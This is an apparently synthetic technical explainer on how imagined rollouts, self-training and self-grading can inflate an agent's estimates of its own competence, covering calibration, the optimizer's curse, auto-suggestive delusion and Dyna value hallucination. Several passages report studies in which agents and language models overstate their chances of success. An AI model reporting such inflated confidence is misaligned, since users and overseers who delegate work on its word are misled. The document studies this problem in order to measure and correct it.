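# Keeping self-generated experience from inflating an agent's own competence estimates

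## What a competence estimate is and where generated experience enters it

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives some signal of how well it is doing. The surroundings can be a warehouse floor, a board game or a folder of source code. Many agents also learn, meaning that experience changes how they act. Some of that experience comes from outside, when people write examples or the environment responds to the agent's actions. The agent generates the rest itself by practising inside a learned simulation, training on its own answers, grading its own work or playing against copies of itself.

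A competence estimate is any figure an agent holds or reports about how well it will do. It is tested against real outcomes, which are results that come from the actual environment, or from a checker independent of the agent, in response to what the agent did. Generated experience is experience in which the agent or its own model supplied the task, the consequences or the verdict. Such experience often makes an agent better at its job, but it can also leave the competence estimate too high or too certain, even in the same training run.

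### A robot with ten real grasps

Take an invented case. A warehouse robot has to lift boxes in loose plastic wrap out of a bin and put them on a conveyor belt. Its policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns a camera image into a movement of the gripper. The robot collects a reward of 1 when a box reaches the belt and 0 at every other step. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

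G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a delayed reward counts. The value function is the robot's learned prediction of the return from a given situation, or from taking a given action in it.

A world model is a learned model of what the environment will do next. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability distribution:

p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action)

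The model predicts whether the grasp will be rewarded as well as how the box will move. Engineers can feed it an action from the policy, feed the predicted state back in, and repeat. The result is an imagined rollout, a complete attempt in which nothing physical moves.

The robot has made 10 real attempts at the wrapped boxes, and 6 of the boxes reached the belt. Its engineers fit a world model to those recordings and to a large stock of older ones with other boxes, since ten attempts are too little data to train a model well. They then run 990 imagined rollouts, and the box reaches the belt in 891 of them, or 90%. The log now holds 1,000 attempts, and pooling them gives a success rate of 89.7%, which comes almost entirely from the world model's predictions.

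These proportions are realistic. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton ran a maze-solving program with up to 100 imagined steps for every real one. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports 3,000 imagined rollouts per training round on a simulated bin-dumping task. Automatic filters kept 553 of them in the first round. Each of its success rates on real robots is based on 25 trials.

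Developers accept this imbalance because real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and often the labour of someone who supervises and resets the scene, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, and a failure can break the object or leave the robot somewhere its plan cannot continue from. *WorldSample* (2026) adds wear on the hardware and the risk of unsafe contact. It also notes that a real attempt shows only the result of the action the robot took, not what would have followed from the alternatives.

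The alternatives also have drawbacks. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) compares three ways to train robots by trial and error. Hand-built simulators give plentiful feedback but differ from reality, real-world training is slow and poses safety risks, and learned world models reduce the need for physical interaction but may be biased. Language-model developers face a similar shortage of problems with human-checked answers.

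### Three kinds of figure, and who acts on them

The robot's competence estimate can be a predicted return, a recorded success rate or a stated confidence.

A predicted return comes from the value function, and the agent uses it to choose between grasps or to decide whether to leave the box for a human picker. It is easily mistaken for the probability of success, which it equals when success earns a single reward of 1 and there is no discounting. But if γ is 0.98 and the box arrives on the twentieth step, an attempt that is certain to succeed has a value of only 0.98¹⁹, about 0.68. Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, separate the two quantities by giving a world model an extra output that predicts whether the task will succeed and how soon. They used that output to steer the agent's actions, reasoning that an agent that maximizes only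 return can get stuck in an unfamiliar setting where rewards are rare.

A recorded success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Trainers use it to choose between versions of a policy, to decide what the agent should practise next and to judge when it is ready for release. Some agents make some of these decisions themselves. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes Voyager, a Minecraft agent that tracks its own skills and chooses new tasks partly by how learnable they look. An error in the record then affects what the agent practises next as well as the decision to release it.

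Stated confidence is the figure an agent reports when someone asks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define it for coding agents as the "probability that I succeed":

P(agent succeeds on task t | information available when asked)

The agent may base its estimate on the bug report alone, a half-finished attempt or a complete patch. A user who trusts the estimate can decide whether to delegate the job, stop a run early if it is likely to fail, or accept high-confidence patches and send the others to a human reviewer.

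Agents also act on their stated confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine coding contracts, each earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. A contract with success probability p has an expected profit of 2p − 1 dollars, so a model that accepts every contract earns about nothing on average, while one that accepts only the contracts it would complete earns about 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were consistent with sensible decision-making given their own estimates of success, but the choices were poor because those estimates were too high.

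The warehouse robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a successful lift earns 1 unit and a dropped box costs 3. Attempting the lift is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75%. A robot that estimates its chance at 90% will attempt the lift, expecting to gain 0.6 units on average. If the true rate is 60%, it loses 0.6 units per attempt on average and should have called a person instead.

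### Task, consequences and verdict

Self-generated content can enter an agent's experience in three places: the task (what the agent has to do and from what starting point), the consequences of its actions, and the verdict on whether it succeeded.

The robot's task can come from the day's orders or from a program that invents practice problems. The consequences of its actions can come from real physics, such as gravity and slippery plastic, or from the world model. The judgment of whether it succeeded can be based on a scale under the belt or on the robot's own signal that the gripper has closed. Gao and colleagues note that this signal does not by itself confirm a secure grasp.

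| Method | Task | Consequences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna planning | outside | self-made | self-made |
| Self-training on majority answers | outside | none beyond the answer | self-made |
| Self-rewarding | either | none beyond the answer | self-made |
| Self-play in a board game | self-made (the opponent) | outside rules, self-made replies | outside |
| Code run against independent tests | outside | outside | outside |
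| Self-invented code task, checked by running it | self-made | outside | outside |

Sutton's Dyna is a family of agents that learn from both real and imagined steps. At each step, the agent gets the next state and the reward from either the world or its world model, then updates its value function and policy the same way in both cases. Only real steps update the world model. In the maze task, the goal is set from outside and stays fixed, but in an imagined step the world model predicts both the movement and the reward.

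In self-training, a model writes answers and then trains on a selection of them, so it matters whether the model or something outside it makes the selection. STaR keeps reasoning whose final answer matches an answer key, which is an external check. Other methods keep the answer the model gives most often and treat it as correct, making it a pseudo-label. In self-rewarding, the model grades its own responses. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes all of these methods and warns that a model that both generates and judges answers may amplify its own systematic biases.

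Self-play is hard to place in the table. When a program such as AlphaZero plays against itself, the rules decide who won, so the result doesn't depend on the program's own judgment. But the opponent is a copy of the program, and the copy's strength is unknown.

The outcome of a task can be real even when the agent made the task itself. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on coding problems that the model invented. In one type of problem, the model proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program and stores the output. The model then has to predict that output, and Python checks whether the two values match. Each success is a real outcome because the interpreter, not the model, determines whether the answer is correct.

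The self-made task affects which problems the success rate describes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sorts feedback by its source, and would count both ordinary test-driven coding and the invented problems as environment-grounded. But Zhao and colleagues reward the proposing role with 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or with zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A problem the solver gets right one time in eight therefore earns 0.875, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. This reward pushes the model towards problems it usually fails. Its success rate on them would be accurate for those problems but a poor guide to how it does on the problems users bring.

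In the most extreme case, models can supply the task, the score and the environment. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, built from a small version of the company's Gemini model. Gemini proposes the tasks and scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. In some experiments, a world model called Genie 3 also generates the environment.

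In the commercial game ASKA, the agent at first passed the threshold on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually passed it on all of them. But Gemini assigned the scores, and it is closely related to the agent, although the team had tuned the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of attempts. Better evidence comes from a test in which people gave the instructions and the game engine determined the outcome. In that test, the retrained agent got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

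### Measuring whether an estimate is right

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the usual definition: among predictions with confidence p, a fraction p turn out correct. No agent makes enough attempts at a confidence of exactly 0.83 to check this directly, so researchers group similar confidences into bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used the binned figures to compute expected calibration error (ECE), now a standard measure:

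ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N the total, acc(b) the share that succeeded and conf(b) the average confidence.

Suppose the robot makes 100 real grasps. Before 60 of them it states 90% confidence, and 42 succeed, or 70%. Before the other 40 it states 60%, and 20 succeed, or 50%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE doesn't show whether the robot was too confident or too cautious. If 28 of those 40 grasps had succeeded, the robot would have been too cautious in that bin and the ECE would still be 0.16. To detect inflation, it therefore helps to also measure overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the success rate. This is 16 points in the original example (78% minus 62%) and 8 points in the altered one (78% minus 70%).

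The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The score penalizes confident failures heavily, since a failure at 90% confidence has a squared gap of 0.81, compared with 0.36 at 60%.

Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

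| What the robot states before the same 100 grasps | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | 0.16 | 0.254 | 0.60 |
| 70% or 50%, after correction | 0 | 0.226 | 0.60 |
| 62% every time | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 |

Correcting the two figures removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. Always stating the overall success rate also gives perfect calibration, and a better Brier score than the robot's original figures, but it does not help in deciding which box to leave for a person.

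Both patterns occur in practice. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Codex review patches by the same model, it predicted 73% success on average, while the true rate was 35%. A simple rescaling reduced the ECE to 0.01, but that kind of rescaling cannot raise the AUROC, which was 0.58. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to assess themselves while doing household tasks in simulated rooms. GPT-6.1 Terra's confidence in its reports of current progress had an AUROC of 0.93, although all eight models were generally overconfident. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged what its last action had changed, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.53. After rescaling, all its confidences for that judgment fell into a single bin. The ECE was a near-perfect 0.0003, but the confidences gave almost no information about which judgments to trust.

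All of these measures compare confidence with success, and they can be computed wherever the successes come from. Suppose the robot states 90% confidence before every grasp of a wrapped box. Its ECE is zero on its 990 imagined attempts but 0.30 on the 10 real ones.

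## Why imagined trials are not evidence of reliability

The warehouse robot's log mixes 10 real grasps with 990 imagined ones, and pooling them can create two errors, either of which can occur without the other. The pooled success rate looks far more certain than it is because the calculation counts each imagined grasp as a new real one. The rate is also likely to be too high if the engineers tried several policies in the world model and kept the one with the best score.

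### False precision

Before the first grasp, the engineers might treat every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior and write it as Beta(1,1). Each success then adds 1 to the first number, and each failure adds 1 to the second. A Beta(a,b) distribution has

mean = a / (a + b)

standard deviation = √( ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)) )

Six successes and four failures therefore give Beta(7,5). Suppose the engineers switch to a world model in which the box reaches the belt in 792 of the 990 rollouts, or 80% instead of 90%. If they count every rollout as a grasp, they get Beta(799,203).

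| Counted as grasps | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% range | Probability that the rate exceeds 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real | Beta(7,5) | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 11% |
| 10 real, 990 imagined | Beta(799,203) | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.77 to 0.82 | over 99.9% |

The last column uses the break-even success rate from the earlier example, above which a lift is worth attempting. Based on the real evidence, there is about a one in nine chance that the robot's success rate is that high. The pooled calculation makes this seem almost certain, so the engineers would let the robot attempt every box and see little reason to run more real trials.

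A biased world model makes this worse, but false precision can arise without one. Suppose the robot has no world model and invents results from its own estimate. It records a success with probability 7/12, updates the estimate as if the grasp had happened, and does this 990 times, using the updated estimate each time. This process is called a Pólya urn. The estimate's standard deviation ends up below 0.016, but the success rate it settles on is random, with almost the same spread as the original Beta(7,5). If a thousand robots did this, their final estimates would average about 0.58, but nearly every robot would be confident in a different success rate.

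### Samples from a fitted model

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a general result about such samples. They use Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity. For a success rate θ, n independent trials carry n / (θ(1 − θ)) units of it. If X is the real data and S is any number of samples from a model fitted only to X, then

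I(X and S together) = I(X)

The proof splits the probability of the whole log into two factors: the probability of the real results given θ, and the probability of the imagined results given the real ones. Once the engineers have fitted the world model, its rollouts depend on its parameters and a random number generator, and how real plastic behaves no longer affects them. So θ appears only in the first factor:

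probability of the log = θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ × (a term without θ)

The pooled calculation used θ⁷⁹⁸(1 − θ)²⁰² instead. With the correct expression, the engineers' distribution stays at Beta(7,5) however many rollouts they run. Dale and colleagues compare this with the bootstrap, a standard method in which statisticians resample their own data many times to judge how uncertain an estimate is. Drawing more resamples does not make the estimate more precise.

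*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) derives the same limit from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. In the robot's case, information about the world passes to the recordings, then to the world model, and then to the rollouts. Each step can lose some of that information but cannot add to it.

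The robot's world model, however, also learned from older recordings of other boxes, which are real data and may carry information about wrapped boxes. How much they carry depends on the assumption that loose plastic slides and folds roughly as other surfaces do. Dale and colleagues argue that synthetic data are best understood as a way of bringing in prior knowledge. If the engineers judged the older recordings to be worth 20 grasps at 80% success, they could add 16 successes and 4 failures to their counts, and running ten thousand more rollouts would not justify adding more. The result is Beta(23,9), with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

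It is hard to decide how many real trials a set of imagined ones should count as. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) measures an equivalent number for language models that imitate people answering surveys. In one example, 40% of real people would give a certain answer, but 60% of simulated people do. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful, and by about 18 it is so narrow that it misses the true figure.

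Huang and colleagues' method takes questions that real people have already answered and finds the largest number of simulated answers at which the interval computed from them still usually covers the real result. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-4o did best on American opinion surveys, where its simulated answers were as informative as those of about 58 real respondents. On school mathematics questions, the equivalent was about 20 or fewer for every model. These are older models, and predicting a crowd's answers differs from predicting one's own success, so the figures don't carry over to robots. But the experiment shows that false precision occurs in practice and that a simulator's usefulness varies with the subject. Measuring that usefulness also required real answers.

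The same limit applies when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write X for the true structure of the task and Z_t for the model after t rounds. If nothing from outside enters the loop, then

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An outside signal S, such as a proof checker or a physical environment, raises the ceiling by I(X; S | Z_t), which is whatever S reveals about the task that the model did not already contain.

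The inequality limits the information available to the model, but not the confidence it reports or the direction of its error. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether responses met a user's requirements, which it had to infer itself. They then retrained it on its own judgments over several rounds. Although the responses stayed the same, the model accepted fewer each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them. Training a model on its own judgments can therefore make it too harsh as well as too generous. Inflated estimates need some further cause, and selection is a common one.

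### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the engineers train ten policies that all succeed on 60% of real boxes. They estimate each policy's success rate with a method that is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 75%, because the policy with the largest positive error ranks first.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated the size of this effect for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the estimate for the best-looking option is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

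The options do not have to be equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option, which has the highest score, with the truly best one. The chosen option's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

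Selection can still be worthwhile. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation of noise apart. Picking the highest score finds the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. The average overestimate in this case is 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 they first printed. The engineers would usually deploy a better policy but, on average, overstate how good it is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also argues that the decisions are not bad but the naive estimate of their value is too optimistic.

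How much harm further search does depends on where the errors come from. A policy's score in the world model has three parts:

imagined score = true success rate + model error + sampling error

Sampling error comes from running a limited number of rollouts, and more rollouts shrink it. Model error comes from the world model's mistakes about the movements a policy makes, such as predicting that a fast sideways pull will not tear the plastic. This error is the same in every rollout of that policy, so averaging over more rollouts does not reduce it. The table shows the average overestimate for the policy with the highest estimated success rate when every policy truly succeeds 60% of the time, assuming the errors are normally distributed and independent between policies.

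| Policies compared | Sampling error only, 24 rollouts each | Sampling error only, 2,400 rollouts each | Model error of 0.1 as well, 2,400 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.33 |

With a perfect world model, running a hundred times as many rollouts cuts the overestimate to a tenth. Extra rollouts barely help if the model has persistent errors, and searching over more policies makes it more likely that the search will find one whose success rate the model overestimates. In the bottom right-hand cell, the engineers have run 2.4 million imagined attempts and would report a 93% success rate for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time. Repeating the test with fresh rollouts would not expose the problem, because they would contain the same model error.

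Choosing the highest-scoring policy adds no bias when all the policies' scores share the same error. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each equally likely to be overrated or underrated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overrated, and the higher score is too high on average. If the errors are always identical, the higher score is right on average. So when a world model makes every box slightly too easy to grip, it inflates all the scores equally, and choosing among them doesn't inflate the result further, though the engineers still have to deal with the shared error.

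The curse can also occur within a single plan. The Columbia post describes a decision tree in which an analyst picks the option that looks better at each branch and then averages the estimated payoffs. Each choice adds some optimism, so the final estimate is too high. An agent that plans by taking the highest predicted value at every step builds up optimism in a similar way, which is why the learning algorithm Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions.

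Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and pull it towards a prior estimate. In the simplest case, with normally distributed errors and true rates, the adjusted score is

average + (score − average) × spread² / (spread² + noise²)

where spread is the standard deviation of the policies' true success rates. If policies average 0.60, the spread is 0.05 and the noise is 0.1, a score of 0.75 shrinks to 0.63. Ben-Haim's objection is that the analyst has to get these distributions from somewhere. It applies with particular force to world models. Engineers who know the sampling error but overlook the model error might enter a noise of 0.01, and the formula would then return 0.74. To find out how large the model error is, they need real trials.

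### Auto-suggestive delusion

A model can also overrate itself without any pooling or search, by treating its own actions as evidence. The problem affects sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how it arises when a model learns from an expert's records and then acts in the expert's place.

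*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a stock trader who has private information about whether a stock is about to rise or fall, trades accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model trained on records of the trades and profits, but not the private information, correctly learns that the trader buys half the time, sells half the time and profits every time.

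Now the model trades for itself. It has no information about where the stock is going, so it picks "buy" at random. It then predicts the result from a history that contains a purchase. In every such history it has seen, the buyer knew the stock would rise, so the model predicts a profit with certainty, although its real chance of one is 50%. It would have been just as certain if it had picked "sell".

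The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose comes from the mathematics of causation, where do(buy) means that someone set the action to "buy" without using the hidden information. The two calculations are

P(profit | buy) = 1

P(profit | do(buy)) = P(rise) × 1 + P(fall) × 0 = 0.5

When an agent sees someone else buy a stock, the purchase is an observation that gives the agent evidence of what the buyer knew. If the agent buys the stock itself, its purchase is an intervention and provides no evidence about the stock. An agent should therefore treat its own actions as interventions and learn only from what happens after them.

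When a model treats its own choices as evidence, this mistake can outweigh real feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The model had learned from an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one by 6, compared with any other machine. Losing on it divides those odds by 3. Choosing a machine and losing on it therefore doubles the odds, so the model becomes more confident that the machine is the best one.

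In one of three 20-round runs, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it explored more and moved towards the best machine. Three runs per method are too few to measure the difference, but the arithmetic shows why the model got stuck.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a language model guesses the author of a research paper. Unsure of the answer, it writes "Maxwell". When it reads the name back as part of the text, it continues as though Maxwell were correct, because a human who wrote the name would normally have known the author. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not solve this, because the model already predicts the people in its training data correctly. The problem is small when the model can observe most of what the expert knew. For example, a trading model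 that saw the expert's private information would have nothing to infer from its own purchase.

Whether further training helps depends on what the new data contain. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on a large amount of its own text will only confirm its biases. Douglas and colleagues found that retraining a model on its own behaviour can remove the delusion, but their data also included what really happened.

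Researchers built a game in which the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. Ten of the settings were the same in every game and five changed. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so a small model trained on their games learned that flipping the switches leads to an open lock. It opened the lock in about 16% of its own games, but its predictions were far too optimistic. The researchers then recorded the model's own attempts, marked each one as a failure if the lock had stayed shut, and trained the model on those records. Its predictions became much more accurate. The researchers' measure of delusion, a statistical distance between the predicted and true chances that the lock was open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

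Learning from other agents' records can also make a model underrate itself. In another game from the same paper, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, while starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later picks. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates those winners will usually start with a heart too, as if it could not be relied on to pick diamonds in the next two rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games leads to optimal play in the limit, provided the model starts with some chance of making every move.

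### What generated experience can do

Imagined practice can be useful despite the data processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already contain every good opening. Real learners have limited computing power and have to work the openings out. AlphaZero did so from the rules alone and became superhuman.

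Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule, by training language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned the little there was to learn, and under another they made no progress. Under a third, they kept improving as training went on and learned a lot of structure. The rule and the starting row fully determined the answer in all three cases, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have had nothing to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues add that a learner may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task.

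Engineers can also use generated examples to give a model knowledge they already have. Dale and colleagues mention rotating training images so that a classifier does not rely on an object's orientation. The rotated copies add no new photographs, but they rule out some bad solutions. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* similarly explains that synthetic samples can smooth an estimate and make it less sensitive to chance patterns in a small data set, though they also introduce some bias.

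The warehouse robot could gain in the same ways. Its world model may imply that pressing a wrapped box against the side of the bin stops the plastic from sliding, even though no recording shows anyone doing it. The robot could find that trick by searching in imagination, and its real success rate might rise from 60% to 75%. But if the world model is wrong about the friction, the trick works only in imagination, and the rollouts look just as good as they would if the model were right.

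Computed results count as evidence when the simulator is exact, as with the rules of chess or a Python interpreter. But for the robot, the engineers need new grasps. They cannot use the original ten, because those came from a policy that did not use the trick.

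## Dyna-style planning: how imagined transitions enter the value function

The warehouse robot's log listed its grasps one by one, so an engineer could separate the 10 real ones from the 990 imagined ones. Dyna-style agents use imagined steps to update the value function directly. The value function stores only its current predictions, not the experience behind them, so an engineer who sees an inflated prediction can't tell from its value whether an imagined step caused it.

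### Sutton's loop

Sutton set out Dyna in 1990 as a loop of eight steps:

1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical.
2. Pick a state x. For a real experience, this is the current state.
3. Choose an action a with the policy.
4. Get the next state y and the reward r, either from the world or from the world model.
5. If the experience was real, update the world model.
6. Move the value of x, written e(x), towards r + γe(y).
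7. Make a more or less likely in state x, depending on whether r + γe(y) came out above or below e(x).
8. Go back to step 1.

The target in step 6 contains one of the agent's own predictions, e(y). Updating one prediction towards another is called bootstrapping. It lets an agent learn before an attempt has finished, but it also passes errors in e(y) to e(x).

Of the three update steps, only step 5, which updates the world model, is restricted to real experience. Without that restriction, the world model would train on its own predictions and become more confident in them, like the robot that invented its own grasp results.

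Sutton tested the loop on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with barriers. The program earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for any other move. He compared 0, 10 and 100 hypothetical steps per real step, averaging each over 100 runs. The route got shorter in all three cases, but it shortened much faster with planning. With 100 hypothetical steps, the program generally followed the shortest route by its fourth trip.

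Planning helps here because reward is rare. Only the last move of the first trip is rewarded, so a program without planning learns one useful move on that trip and about one more on each later trip. A program with planning can work backwards from the goal through its model, and by the end of the second trip its policy reaches almost back to the start. The hypothetical steps are accurate because the maze is deterministic and the model is a table of moves the program has already seen. The program uses these steps to work out what its recorded moves imply, but gains no new information about the maze from them.

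### Counting only real trials

A table of past moves goes out of date if the maze changes. Sutton tested this with two versions of Dyna-Q, which stores a value Q(x, a) for each action in each state and updates it by

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)]

Here β is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus of ε√n to the model's predicted reward, where n is the number of time steps since the program last tried action a in state x in real experience. If ε is 0.001, an action untried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 0.1.

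Imagined tries do not reset n. If they did, a program taking ten imagined steps for each real one would keep shrinking the bonus for actions it had only imagined. Dyna-Q+ is thus an early example of an agent that tracks its real trials separately, although it uses the record to decide where to explore, not to judge how well it will do.

In the blocking experiment, a wall closed the short route after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Both versions of Dyna-Q reliably found the new route after about 800 more steps. In the shortcut experiment, the programs had 3,000 steps to learn a long route before a shorter one opened, and the long one stayed open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. During the first 3,000 steps, Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less than it could have because its bonus kept it re-exploring.

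The two experiments differ in the direction of the model's error. After the short route was blocked, the old model made it look better than it was, so the program went there and hit the wall. In the shortcut experiment, the model made part of the maze look worse than it was, and without a bonus, nothing led the program to explore there. Real experience tends to correct optimistic errors because the agent acts on them, but it can't correct optimism about a state the agent can never reach.

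### Hallucinated values

A table can only repeat transitions that happened. A neural network generalizes, and may predict a state that cannot occur. Suppose an agent stands just east of a wall, where the action "west" leaves it in place and is really worth 1. The network has seen "west" move the agent one cell over in thousands of open cells, so it predicts a position inside the wall. No real experience has ever updated the value of that position, which is still at an arbitrary starting figure of 5. With no reward for the move and a discount of 0.9, the agent updates the action towards

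0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

With a learning rate of 0.1, one such update raises the value from 1 to 1.35, and ten raise it to about 3.3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about Dyna-Q: an agent may reinforce a wrong value many times if its model has stored one incorrect transition. Occasional real attempts do not correct the error. If the agent actually walks into the wall once for every ten imagined updates, and each real attempt pulls the value towards 1, the value still settles between 4.0 and 4.3. The error then spreads to neighbouring cells, shrinking by 10% with each step.

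Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that planning impedes learning of a good policy when it updates the values of real states towards those of simulated states. If a simulated state is possible but the agent rarely visits it, its value may be as arbitrary as that of an impossible state.

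The study compared four kinds of Dyna, pairing each of two models with each of two types of update. A successor model predicts what follows an action, and a predecessor model predicts what came before a state. One-step updates bootstrap from the next state, while multi-step updates add up several rewards before bootstrapping.

| Variant | What an imagined update does |
|---|---|
| One-step successor | moves a state's value towards that of the imagined state after it |
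| Multi-step successor | moves a real state's value towards that of an imagined state several steps later |
| One-step predecessor | moves an imagined earlier state's value towards that of the state after it, which may also be imagined |
| Multi-step predecessor | moves an imagined earlier state's value towards that of a real state |

Only the last of these always bootstraps from a real state. If its model generates a position inside the wall, the update uses a real cell's value to change that position's value, not the other way around.

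Aminmansour and colleagues first tested the variants in BorderWorld, a 42 by 42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. They deliberately gave every agent a model with one flaw, predicting moves into the border, and started all values at 1. The three variants that bootstrap from simulated states soon stopped improving. After 100,000 steps, they had high values for the cells along the border, and the agents headed there instead of to the goal. The multi-step predecessor variant kept collecting rewards, as did a one-step predecessor variant, which also avoids bootstrapping from simulated states because it takes only a single step back from real experience.

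BorderWorld shows that the mechanism works, but the researchers built it to produce the fault, so they also ran three standard control problems with models learned from 100,000 recorded steps. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable variants did worse than plain Q-learning, which does no planning, so their imagined updates did harm. The multi-step predecessor variant did best. The results were less clear in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole. All the variants except multi-step successor beat Q-learning there, and the gaps narrowed when the models kept learning during the test.

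Hallucinated values cannot explain all of this. The single-step-back variant also avoids them, yet it did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spreads rewards too slowly. Some of the multi-step variant's advantage may therefore come from spreading rewards faster. Predecessor models also have a drawback, which is that the probable previous state depends on how the agent usually behaves, and this changes as the agent learns.

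A more accurate world model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings plus short imagined rollouts. Some states are so far from every recorded state that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. The agent uses these states' values as targets but never simulates an action from them, so it never updates those values. Existing methods failed completely on most tasks when the researchers replaced the learned model with the environment's true dynamics.

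The values in these experiments grew exponentially. Explaining them would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10. In a small test environment, correcting only the values of the edge-of-reach states fixed learning. For larger problems, Sims and colleagues make the value function itself pessimistic. A penalty for uncertainty about the world model can't solve the problem, because it shrinks to zero as the model becomes perfect.

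### The max operator and double Q-learning

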